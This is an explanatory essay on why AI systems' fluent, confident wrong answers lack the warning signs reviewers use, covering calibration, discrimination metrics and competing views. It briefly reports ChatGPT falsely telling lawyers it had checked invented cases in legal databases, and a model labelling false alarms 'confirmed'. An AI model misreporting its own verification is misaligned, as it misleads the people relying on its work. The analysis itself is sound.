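# Fluent, confident wrong answers from AI and the loss of error cues

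## What error cues are and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models make mistakes, and their wrong answers usually read just like correct ones. People who review the work of human experts listen for signs of doubt, such as a pause or a "probably", and check more carefully where they find them. If a model's wrong answers lack these signs, reviewers have to find the errors some other way.

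The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives a small example from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above the search results. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the system answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. The answer linked to Facebook photographs with no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Google's answer gave only one year, whereas a music historian who remembered both might have said, "1986, I think, though I've seen 1987 as well," and the listener would have known what to look up. Historians also get dates wrong without showing any doubt, and how often experts do so is disputed.

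Such errors are a minority. Oumi, an AI startup that ran 4,326 searches on the newspaper's behalf, found that AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. Google disputes the test, partly because the question set contained mistakes. At 91%, a reader sees about ten correct answers for each wrong one.

### Why smooth prose can carry a false statement

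A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities in training, which begins with predicting the next word across a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this collection provides examples of fluent language but doesn't label statements as true or false.

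Fluency and truth depend on different things. Spelling and closing brackets follow regular patterns, so mistakes of that sort disappear as models grow. Other facts follow no pattern, and OpenAI illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of correctly labeled photographs, but if the labels gave each animal's birthday, even the most advanced program would keep making errors, because birthdays follow no pattern. In the same way, a model can write a faultless sentence containing a date it has no way of getting right. Later stages of training remove some of these errors and leave others.

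*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, attributes errors to fitting a model to the patterns of language. It doesn't blame writing one token at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, instead blames developers' choice to optimise for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction. He calls the results "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, and under either one an answer can be polished without being accurate.

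Fluent writing can go from correct to incorrect between one sentence and the next. *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* reproduces a comparison of two business deals written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. In one deal, party A takes a lump sum from party B and nothing afterwards; in the other, they share revenue. The model correctly wrote that without revenue sharing, A "has no ongoing financial stake in the venture's commercial success". Its next sentence was "Additionally, A bears all the risk if sales disappoint." This is backwards, since A already has the money and B bears the risk. Both sentences are well formed, and "Additionally" joins them as if the second followed from the first.

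### Hallucinations and error cues

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's definition covers only plausible false statements. The word comes from medicine, where it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Cossio (2025) notes the difference between the two meanings in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* and adds that a model often gives no explicit sign that it has made the content up.

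Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Researchers call this kind of error an extrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's own prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A reader can catch that miscount by looking at the word, but can't catch the wrong birthday by looking at the question. Reviewers therefore most need a sign in the answer that it may be wrong when the error is extrinsic.

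An error cue is any feature of an answer or its delivery that is more common when the answer is wrong. A feature can be a cue even if the speaker feels no doubt and some wrong answers lack it. A hedge, a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I think" that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, is a cue only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

A hypothetical example shows how much a listener can learn from such a cue. Suppose an expert gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and hedges 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. That makes 6 hedged wrong answers and 18 hedged right ones, so a hedged answer is wrong 6 times in 24, or 25% of the time. An unhedged answer is wrong 4 times in 76, or about 5% of the time. If the expert hedged right and wrong answers at the same rate, both figures would be 10%, and the hedges wouldn't help a listener spot errors,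 however many there were.

Error cues can also come from outside the answer. The Wikipedia page with two opening dates for the Marley museum could have alerted a careful reader, but only one who followed the link. Inconsistency is harder to classify. The three dates a model gave for Kalai's birthday contradict one another, but a person who asks once sees only one of them.

### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

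The word "confidence" covers several quantities in discussions of AI, and they can move independently.

Internal confidence is the estimated probability that a model's answer is right. Researchers can compute it from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or ask the model for a percentage. Ordinary users seldom see it.

Expressed confidence is how sure the wording of an answer sounds. Hedges lower it, while precision and words like "certainly" raise it. Kalai and colleagues contrast the reply "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". Neither contains a hedge, but the exact date commits the speaker to far more. A percentage stated in the answer itself also counts as expressed confidence.

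Perceived confidence is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right. It depends on the answer's wording, what the reader knows, and how much the reader trusts the system. It can differ greatly from the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which the model assigns its chosen option a probability of 0.46 and the reader assigns it 0.95.

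Expressed confidence is hard to measure because words don't correspond to exact probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recruited ten people for each of seven languages and showed them answers whose phrasing ran from very doubtful to very sure. Each person gave a lower and an upper bound, as percentages, for how confident the model sounded in its answer. In English, the bounds averaged 39% and 61%, so a typical reader took a single phrase to cover a range of more than twenty percentage points. These ratings measure how sure the model sounded to readers. Whether readers believed the answers has to be measured separately.

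Fluent text is grammatical and well put together. Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes the text in, so it varies with the reader. A well-drafted tax clause is fluent text, but most people read it slowly. They can read "mtg moved 3pm" without effort, even though it is barely a sentence. The fluency heuristic, the habit of taking ease of reading as a sign of truth or competence, concerns processing fluency. Text can also be fluent while expressing doubt. The people who judged the English phrases for Terranova and colleagues rated their fluency at about 4.4 out of 5 on average, although three quarters of the phrases expressed less than high confidence.

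### Calibration and discrimination

Numerical confidence can be evaluated for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination, which psychologists often call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

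The table lists ten imaginary answers, seven right and three wrong, with three confidence signals that a system might attach to them.

| Answer | Outcome | Two-level signal | Constant signal | Near-certain signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | Right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | Right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | Right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | Right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
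| 6 | Right | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 7 | Right | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | Wrong | 50% | 70% | 99% |
| 9 | Wrong | 50% | 70% | 99% |
| 10 | Wrong | 50% | 70% | 99% |

The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across a set of bins. Each bin groups answers with similar confidence, its gap is the difference between their average confidence and their accuracy, and larger bins get more weight. With the two-level signal, all five answers at 90% were correct, a gap of 10 points. Two of the five answers at 50% were correct, which is 40% and again a gap of 10 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

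The constant signal has zero calibration error because it assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and 70% of the answers are right. But it doesn't help a reviewer find the three errors.

The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it shows this failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With the two-level signal, the right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6, so the AUROC is (15 + 3) / 21, or about 0.86. With the constant signal, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

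The near-certain signal has the opposite fault. It is adapted from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), in which every correct response gets 100% confidence and every incorrect one gets 99%. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the calibration error is about 0.30 because answers at 99% are never right. A reader who took the 99% at face value would accept all three mistakes, but could catch them all after learning that the system gives 99% only to wrong answers.

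Calibration error also depends on how answers are grouped. If all ten answers go in one bin, the two-level signal also scores zero, because its average confidence of 70% equals its accuracy. Agreement on average is therefore a weak test, and real models can pass it while failing at discrimination. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. With no further context, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% confidence and got 63% of the matches right, but across four versions of the task, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.015, which is effectively zero. In the version without context, DeepSeek V4 failed at both average agreement and discrimination, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 23%. Three other models were,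 if anything, more confident when wrong.

Lee used only three texts on one topic, so these figures are weak evidence of how models do in general. Servajean and Servajean ran 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task on simple two-way judgments, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The confidence ratings of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 did separate right answers from wrong ones, to varying degrees. Confidence ratings are nearly useless for some models on some tasks, and a score from one task is a poor guide to how informative a model's ratings will be on another.

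Servajean and Servajean also warn that AUROC can mislead when models differ in skill. A model that is better at the task has more evidence when it rates its own answer, so its AUROC may be higher even if it is no better at judging itself. To correct for this, they use a method from psychology. They measure how well the model does the task (d′), calculate how well an ideal observer would have to do it to produce the same confidence ratings (meta-d′), and divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available evidence. Every model they tested scored above 0.5 on every task, but none reached 1.

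### Overreliance and the reviewer's problem

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. It is a behavior, distinct from the reader's trust in the system, and a reader who habitually accepts answers overrelies only when those answers are wrong. Rejecting every answer would prevent overreliance, but it would also discard the correct answers. Reviewers therefore need a way to decide which answers to check.

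Servajean and Servajean suggest that people could concentrate their checking on the outputs that a system reports as unreliable. Reviewers of human work already do something similar when they listen for hedging. In the earlier example, an expert makes 10 errors in 100 answers and hedges 24 of the answers. A reviewer with time to check 24 answers finds 6 of the errors by choosing the hedged ones. If a model makes the same 10 errors but words all 100 answers with the same assurance, 24 random checks will find between 2 and 3 errors on average. A sensible reviewer would do better than random by starting with answers where a mistake would do the most harm or where the subject is obscure. The human advantage also depends on the assumption that the expert, who is invented, hedges errors three times as often as correct answers. Real experts may do better or much worse, so the example doesn't show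 how much a reviewer actually loses when expressed confidence no longer varies with accuracy.

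## The case that AI errors come without warning signs

According to the missing-cue view, AI errors lack the warning signs of human errors, so ordinary review fails on them. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for this view in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They observe that people have spent centuries building checks suited to human mistakes. Language models make different kinds of mistakes, which those checks may miss.

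### Human errors and the checks that fit them

The argument starts with human errors, which tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. They also tend to cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People make more errors when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to reveal what they don't know, so someone who makes mistakes in calculus is likely to answer some calculus questions with "I don't know". Anyone who knows the person can therefore guess fairly well when to be careful.

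Institutions design checks around patterns in human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments. Schneier and Sanders also list copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts. These checks depend on human cues to very different degrees. Rotating dealers works because fatigue predicts error, but counting instruments works whether or not the surgeon showed any doubt, and double-entry bookkeeping would expose a model's mistake as readily as a clerk's. The view that AI errors lack warning signs is most plausible for reviews in which an editor, a senior lawyer or a journal referee reads a draft and decides where to look harder.

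Schneier and Sanders write that AI errors come at seemingly random times, without clustering around particular topics, and that a model is just as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. In their example, a model may correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then get wrong what money is. Users therefore can't assume that a model has the easy part of a task right because it got the hard part right.

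The weaker half of this argument is the claim that AI errors don't cluster. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician finds chatbots mostly right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the cutting edge, and every model the writer asked made the same mistake about infinite-dimensional categories. These errors cluster at the edge of knowledge, much as human errors do. The birthday example from Kalai and colleagues also suggests clustering, around facts that follow no pattern. But the argument doesn't need this claim. A reader who knows that a topic is obscure can be careful with every answer about it, and still can't tell the wrong answers from the right ones if they all sound equally confident.

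The claim that models are equally confident when right and wrong thus matters most, but Schneier and Sanders offer no measurements of it. They also concede that some odd behavior in models is more human than it looks. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers to opinion polls.

### Five ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, examines five methods people use to decide whether to believe a claim they find online, and argues that each works badly for claims made by a chatbot.

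One method is to believe a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be such an authority because it has a model of what people write, not of the world they write about. His example is two lawyers who cited invented cases in court in 2023. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Magnus considers a counterexample, a small model that formed an internal picture of the Othello board from game records, but he replies that its training data contained nothing except games. Many current systems can search the web, and how much of the world a language model represents is disputed. The missing-cue view doesn't depend on that dispute, because even a system with an excellent model of the world would leave readers with the same problem if it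 gave no sign when a claim fell outside that model.

Magnus's argument about style is more relevant here. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up the language while learning the subject. He borrows two terms from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, "interactional expertise" for command of a field's language and "contributory expertise" for something closer to real competence in it. In people, the two occur together often enough for a reader to take the first as evidence of the second. A chatbot can have the language without the competence, so its style is not evidence that it knows the subject.

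Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus thinks this still works for rejecting claims. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use, and it said the proponents were William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Two of the three are clearly wrong from the thesis's name alone. Accepting a claim because it sounds plausible is riskier. A person usually signals whether a remark is a guess or an assertion, but Magnus holds that how timid or confident a chatbot sounds does not depend on what it claims. He gives no data for this empirical claim.

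A fourth method is to test the source on something the reader already knows. Magnus calls this calibration, though he doesn't mean the match between stated confidence and accuracy. This works with a human source because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a well-known topic related to the thesis, quite well, and then give a terrible account of the thesis itself. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT gave a warning sign by replying that it had no information. It produced the false paragraphs only after he had discussed inductive risk with it, an ordinary change in the conversation that removed the warning.

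The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that a reader who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot. Schneier and Sanders, however, recommend asking a model the same question in slightly different ways and combining the answers, since a machine doesn't get annoyed. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai support this advice, because anyone who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong.

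Magnus allows that other methods may exist and that readers can combine these five, and he doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy. His example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022 and 2023. His argument about style has held up best, because models have become better writers since.

### What experts say about flawed AI work

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at UCLA, describes the same break between style and competence in mathematics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2025 interview *Terence Tao*, he said that basic mistakes quickly reveal a bad human proof, while a bad AI proof can look "superficially flawless". The error is often subtle and, once found, turns out to be one that no person would have made. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, he said that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, emphasizing the wrong things, but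 that AI "has broken that signal".

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) uses the word "smell" for the first impression experienced readers get of an argument, well before they check the steps. A proof smells better if it explains why the result holds and which step overcomes the main difficulty. In some fields, papers routinely run past a hundred pages and referees don't always check them line by line, so they increasingly rely on smell. An AI-generated proof can pass this test and still assert, for instance, that all odd numbers are prime.

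Tao compares AI with bad mathematicians, but good mathematicians also write flawed proofs that smell fine. Live Science reports that an audience applauded Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's last theorem, and newspapers celebrated it, before a reviewer found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to fix. Smell helps a referee tell competent authors from incompetent ones, but it helps less in finding the wrong step in a competent author's proof. Losing it should therefore do the most harm where reviewers receive work from strangers.

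The software project curl is in that position. Its program for transferring data runs on billions of devices, and for years the project paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that about two thirds of the 415 reports received so far had identified neither a security problem nor an ordinary bug. Those reports had taken little time to handle because they were easy to spot. On 28 December 2023, the project received a report of an alleged memory error that was detailed, written in proper English, and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, questioned the reporter repeatedly, and closed the case that afternoon. He suspected, but couldn't be certain, that a model had written the replies. He concluded that worthless reports are worse when they are better made.

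Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, had a similar experience with a legal brief. He was handling a dispute over evidence in an insurance case when he received ten pages with 27 legal citations, about nine of them wrong in some way. In a 2025 order for the Central District of California, he wrote that the cited authorities persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more and found that they didn't exist. At first he queried only two citations. The lawyers removed those but left the other errors in, and Wilner discovered the rest only after he demanded an explanation. He found the false citations because he wanted to read the cases, and the brief's wording had made him more inclined to believe them.

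These witnesses describe errors that somebody eventually caught, and none of them counts how often a flawed AI text looked bad at first sight. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured a related cue, the complexity of the writing. They searched the abstracts of about two million preprints for statistical traces of AI writing. Among preprints from 2023 to June 2024, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue if the abstract had no such traces, but a lower chance if it did. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

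The reversed cue could still help an editor who knew which papers had AI help, since they could treat complex prose in those papers as a bad sign. An editor who didn't know would see both groups mixed together, with the two patterns working against each other. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the reversal, and publication reflects a paper's general merit more than whether it contains errors.

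Flawed AI work has since become much rarer in some of these settings. Curl closed its bounty on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so many junk reports, but by April Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, he wrote that every recent report involved AI and that the reports were typically accurate, often with code that reproduces the flaw. In mathematics, *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of the work in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. It found no confirmed substantive error that still stood in the principal results, but did not rule out gaps in the proofs.

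Better accuracy doesn't make the remaining errors easier to see. In *Terence Tao*, Nicholson (2026) reports that Tao judged in March that AI now saves more time than it wastes in mathematics, but warned that it can produce polished arguments whose weak step is hard to spot. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a group of open-source models, states that models rarely make surface mistakes in papers, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

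In a small example from May 2026, someone scanned curl's code with Mythos, an Anthropic model, and the resulting analysis listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts on his blog that his team spent hours on the list and ended up with one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Because all five findings were labelled "confirmed", the label couldn't help the team decide which to doubt.

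### The reviewer's arithmetic

A variant of the earlier hedging expert example shows how much extra checking or accuracy would make up for a missing cue. A human author again makes 10 errors in 100 answers, but hesitates on 6 of the wrong answers and 14 of the right ones. The reviewer has time to check those 20. A check always reveals whether an answer is right, so the reviewer catches 6 errors and misses 4.

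If a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers but sounds equally sure in all of them, then on average 20 random checks catch 2 errors, and catching 6 takes 60 checks. Twenty random checks would catch 6 or more errors only about one time in 250, and would miss all 10 about one time in 10.

| Source of the 100 answers | Errors | Answers checked | Errors caught, on average | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
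| Author who hesitates on 20 answers | 10 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Model with no cue | 10 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Model with no cue, three times the checking | 10 | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Model with no cue and half the errors | 5 | 20 | 1 | 4 |

The author hesitates on 60% of the wrong answers but on only 20% of all answers, so checking the hesitant answers catches three times as many errors as checking the same number at random. The last row shows that accuracy can make up for the lack of this cue. If the model makes 5 errors instead of 10, random checking leaves 4, the same as with the hesitant author. A reader may therefore be better off with a very accurate model, even though each of its errors is harder to find.

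Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich doubts that accuracy is enough in his field. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), he imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. Readers normally judge a paper by signals such as the quality of its exposition and its handling of special cases. If all the papers come from a single source, he argues, these signals "provide no differentiation", and a reader has to suspect every paper equally. A reader who checked 20 of the papers at random each day would find the flawed one, on average, one day in five.

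Kontorovich anticipates the objection that the published literature is probably less than 99% correct already. He answers that mathematicians have developed a sense of which human papers to rely on. He thinks even 99.999% accuracy from AI wouldn't be enough, because nobody could safely build on a theorem without checking it, and he would rather have ten papers a year with computer-checked proofs. This is a reasonable standard for theorems that will support other theorems. For someone looking up when a museum opened, halving the error rate would be as good as restoring the warning signs.

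### What the argument assumes

Real reviewers lose as much as the one in the example only if human work contains cues that help reveal errors, model output contains no such cues, and reviewers were using the cues in human work.

Hesitation helped the reviewer because it accompanied 60% of the wrong answers and only about 16% of the right ones. Researchers could test the assumption that human cues are informative by recording experts' answers to questions with known solutions. An AUROC near 0.5 for hesitation would refute the assumption, because it would mean that hesitation distinguishes wrong answers from right ones little better than chance. The argument would also be much weaker if experts hesitated over small errors but stated serious ones firmly.

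To refute the assumption that AI errors come without warning signs, researchers would have to show that something readers can see in a model's answers, such as a hedge or a vague date, is an error cue. The assumption can also be partly wrong. If a model hedged 20 answers and 4 of its 10 errors were among them, the reviewer would catch those 4 by checking the hedged answers, making up half of the loss caused by the missing cue. A signal that exists only in the model's internal probabilities wouldn't refute the assumption, since readers don't see it, but developers might be able to turn it into a visible cue.

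The evidence that reviewers used human cues is mostly testimony. Klowden and Tao say that referees rely on smell, and Stenberg's team used to dismiss bad reports quickly, but Wilner looked up cases that he had found persuasive. An experiment could give two groups of reviewers the same expert answers and the same limited time, with the hesitations and hedges removed from one group's copies. If both groups caught the same number of errors, reviewers would lose nothing without the cues, however informative the cues had been.

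## Three other views of the problem

The missing-cue view depends on a comparison with human experts, whose errors supposedly show in how they speak or write. Some researchers reject the comparison because they think people are just as fluent and sure when they are wrong. Others accept that a model's ordinary answers lack warning signs but think developers can add them. A third view is that readers should stop judging answers by their wording, whether a person or a model wrote them.

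### The shared-failing view

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word for a language model's errors. In a 2026 StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he preferred "confabulation", the psychologists' term for a fluent false account given without intent to deceive. He bases this on a theory of memory in which events change the strengths of connections in the brain instead of being stored like files, and a person remembers an event by using those connections to construct a plausible account. If the event was years ago, some details will be right and others wrong, and the person may be no more confident of the right ones. Such confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so a listener couldn't use it to tell which details were right.

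Hinton compares chatbots to John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified under oath about the Watergate cover-up. Dean described meetings in the Oval Office without knowing that tapes existed. He credited remarks to the wrong people and placed people in meetings they hadn't attended, but he was right about the cover-up. Hinton cites a study by the psychologist Ulric Neisser and says that Dean wasn't lying. He says chatbots do much the same as Dean, because they don't store strings of words and have to construct an answer when someone asks. He concludes that confabulating makes them "much more like people, not less like people".

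Other researchers share his account of human memory. On a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), the memory researcher Ciara Greene said that memory's flaws reflect how it fundamentally works and are not "just glitches". She wasn't discussing AI, but Bentley and Naughtin (2023) compare it with humans in *Both humans and AI hallucinate*. They describe human confabulation as guessing from limited knowledge, largely without awareness, and say that models also fill gaps, though for different reasons.

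The full argument has three premises. People, including experts, often give false accounts that they believe. They sound as sure of these as of true ones. Reviewers have never been good at telling the two apart by how an expert speaks or writes. If all three premises are true, confident errors are an old problem, and an institution loses no useful warning when it replaces a human author with a model that makes as many mistakes.

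Hinton's remarks support only part of this argument. He doesn't discuss reviewers or say whether Dean hesitated more over the details he got wrong. Dean was also recalling conversations as a witness, which is a different task from reading a scan or interpreting a statute.

Many people who prefer the word "confabulation" don't hold the shared-failing view. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for changing the metaphor because precise language helps people understand the technology. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in the treatment of infectious diseases, uses the term because clinicians will recognise it, but also cautions that an authoritative style can make a model's confabulations hard to detect, a point closer to the missing-cue view.

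The clinical meaning of "confabulation" provides an argument against Hinton. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) explain that doctors see confabulation mostly in patients with severe memory impairment, such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. Healthy people check a retrieved memory against other memories and the task at hand, and confabulations occur when this checking fails. If this checking also makes people hesitate, a healthy expert's hesitation will reveal some errors that a patient would state firmly. De Boer and colleagues think that people and models behave alike, since both fill gaps with coherent material, but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. They do, however, give an example of a mistake that healthy people share with models. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both may confidently answer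 "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

In a talk in Toronto, Hinton went further and said that confabulations are "exactly what people do". Gary Marcus disputes this in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) also treats AI errors as distinct, because no belief or intention lies behind them, whereas researchers trace human misinformation to biased thinking or attempts to deceive. The shared-failing view can still hold, because it requires human errors to be as hard to spot as a model's, and errors with different origins can look the same in writing.

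Someone who holds this view would expect reviewers to catch about the same share of errors in expert work and AI work, if the errors are equally hard to spot. They would advise a hospital to give a consultant's opinion the same second reading as an AI draft, and a law firm to check a senior partner's citations as strictly as a chatbot's. Both would choose between people and models by their measured error rates and ignore how sure either sounds.

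### The recoverable-doubt view

Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, attributes the problem to communication. "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," he says in an article from UC Irvine (2025). He calls this the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap, the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Models don't usually include wording that reflects their internal confidence, so Steyvers proposes adding it. An answer might begin "I am not sure the answer is A" when confidence is low and "I am sure the answer is A" when it is high. This wording would provide error cues if the model's internal confidence helped predict whether its answer was right.

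A system can also look for doubt by comparing several answers to the same question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D. Software that asked ten times could report the disagreement. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets such inconsistency as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer.

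On this view, a model's probabilities or its repeated answers to the same question contain information about whether a particular answer is right. The model's ordinary wording leaves that information out. Readers would make better decisions if they had it, so developers should measure the model's uncertainty and show it to them.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", a term they use more narrowly than Hinton does. They mean claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that irrelevant details such as the software's random choices can change them. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception. If a model gives the same wrong dose ten times out of ten, a reader who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be more confident in the mistake.

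De Boer and colleagues doubt that models can judge themselves well, describing the self-monitoring of GPT-4 and GPT-5 as rudimentary and highly dependent on the prompt. This is a problem for any method that simply asks a model how sure it is, but less so for methods that compare its answers from outside, since the model doesn't have to detect its own inconsistency.

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander combines a comparison to humans with the idea of hidden doubt. He writes that AIs say false things "for the same reason you do", and describes a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes an essay saying Thomas Edison invented it in 1910. The essay has perhaps one chance in a million of earning a mark, and most students leave the page blank because they would be ashamed to sound like idiots. Training rewards a model for a lucky guess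 and doesn't punish a wrong one, so the model learns to guess every time. Later training only partly removes the habit.

Alexander believes that a model gives its best guess "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small". He cites research in which internal features related to deception were active while a model hallucinated. This supports his view only indirectly, because those features could be active during many false statements and still be a poor way to separate right answers from wrong ones. His comparison also partly supports the missing-cue view, because a teacher can tell from a blank page that a student doesn't know the answer but can't tell this from the model's invented essay.

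If the recoverable-doubt view is right, a score computed from the model will rank most right answers above most wrong ones, and people who see the score will accept fewer errors without rejecting many more correct answers. A hospital following this view would choose a system that marks doubtful claims, try it on past cases with known outcomes, and send the doubtful claims to a specialist. A law firm could run the same research question several times and have an associate start by checking the citations that changed.

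### The checking view

The checking view makes acceptance of an answer depend on evidence from outside it. Kontorovich's demand for computer-checked proofs applies this standard to mathematics.

According to this argument, any feature of a text can accompany a false claim, including a careful tone, a precise number or a statement of 95% confidence. Whether the claim is true depends on evidence outside the answer, such as a statute or a patient's blood test. Readers who can check that evidence don't need to judge the wording, and those who can't shouldn't act on the answer if a mistake would be serious.

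*Black Box Warning* describes a plan that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote for treating a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organized, and could have looked sound to a nonspecialist. It recommended starting HIV drugs immediately, although a randomized trial had shown that this increases deaths compared with waiting. It also recommended treating the raised pressure around the brain with medication, although guidelines call for removing cerebrospinal fluid. A doctor could have found both mistakes by checking the guidelines, but not by looking for signs of hesitation in the plan.

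De Boer and colleagues describe a psychiatric practice called reality testing, in which therapists encourage patients who hallucinate to ask "Does this make sense?" and "Do others perceive this too?" Developers can build comparable checks by having a model re-examine its answer, having other models criticise it, or linking it to retrieved documents. These checks aren't equally independent, because a model often fails to detect its own polished errors, and models trained on similar text may make the same ones. Documents from reliable sources provide better evidence if someone reads them.

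Outside sources can also mislead. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overviews cited as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. A reader who only checked that the cited page existed would have accepted the claim. Shao adds that fact-checkers struggle with subtle errors such as fake citations, partly because of limited budgets and the volume of material.

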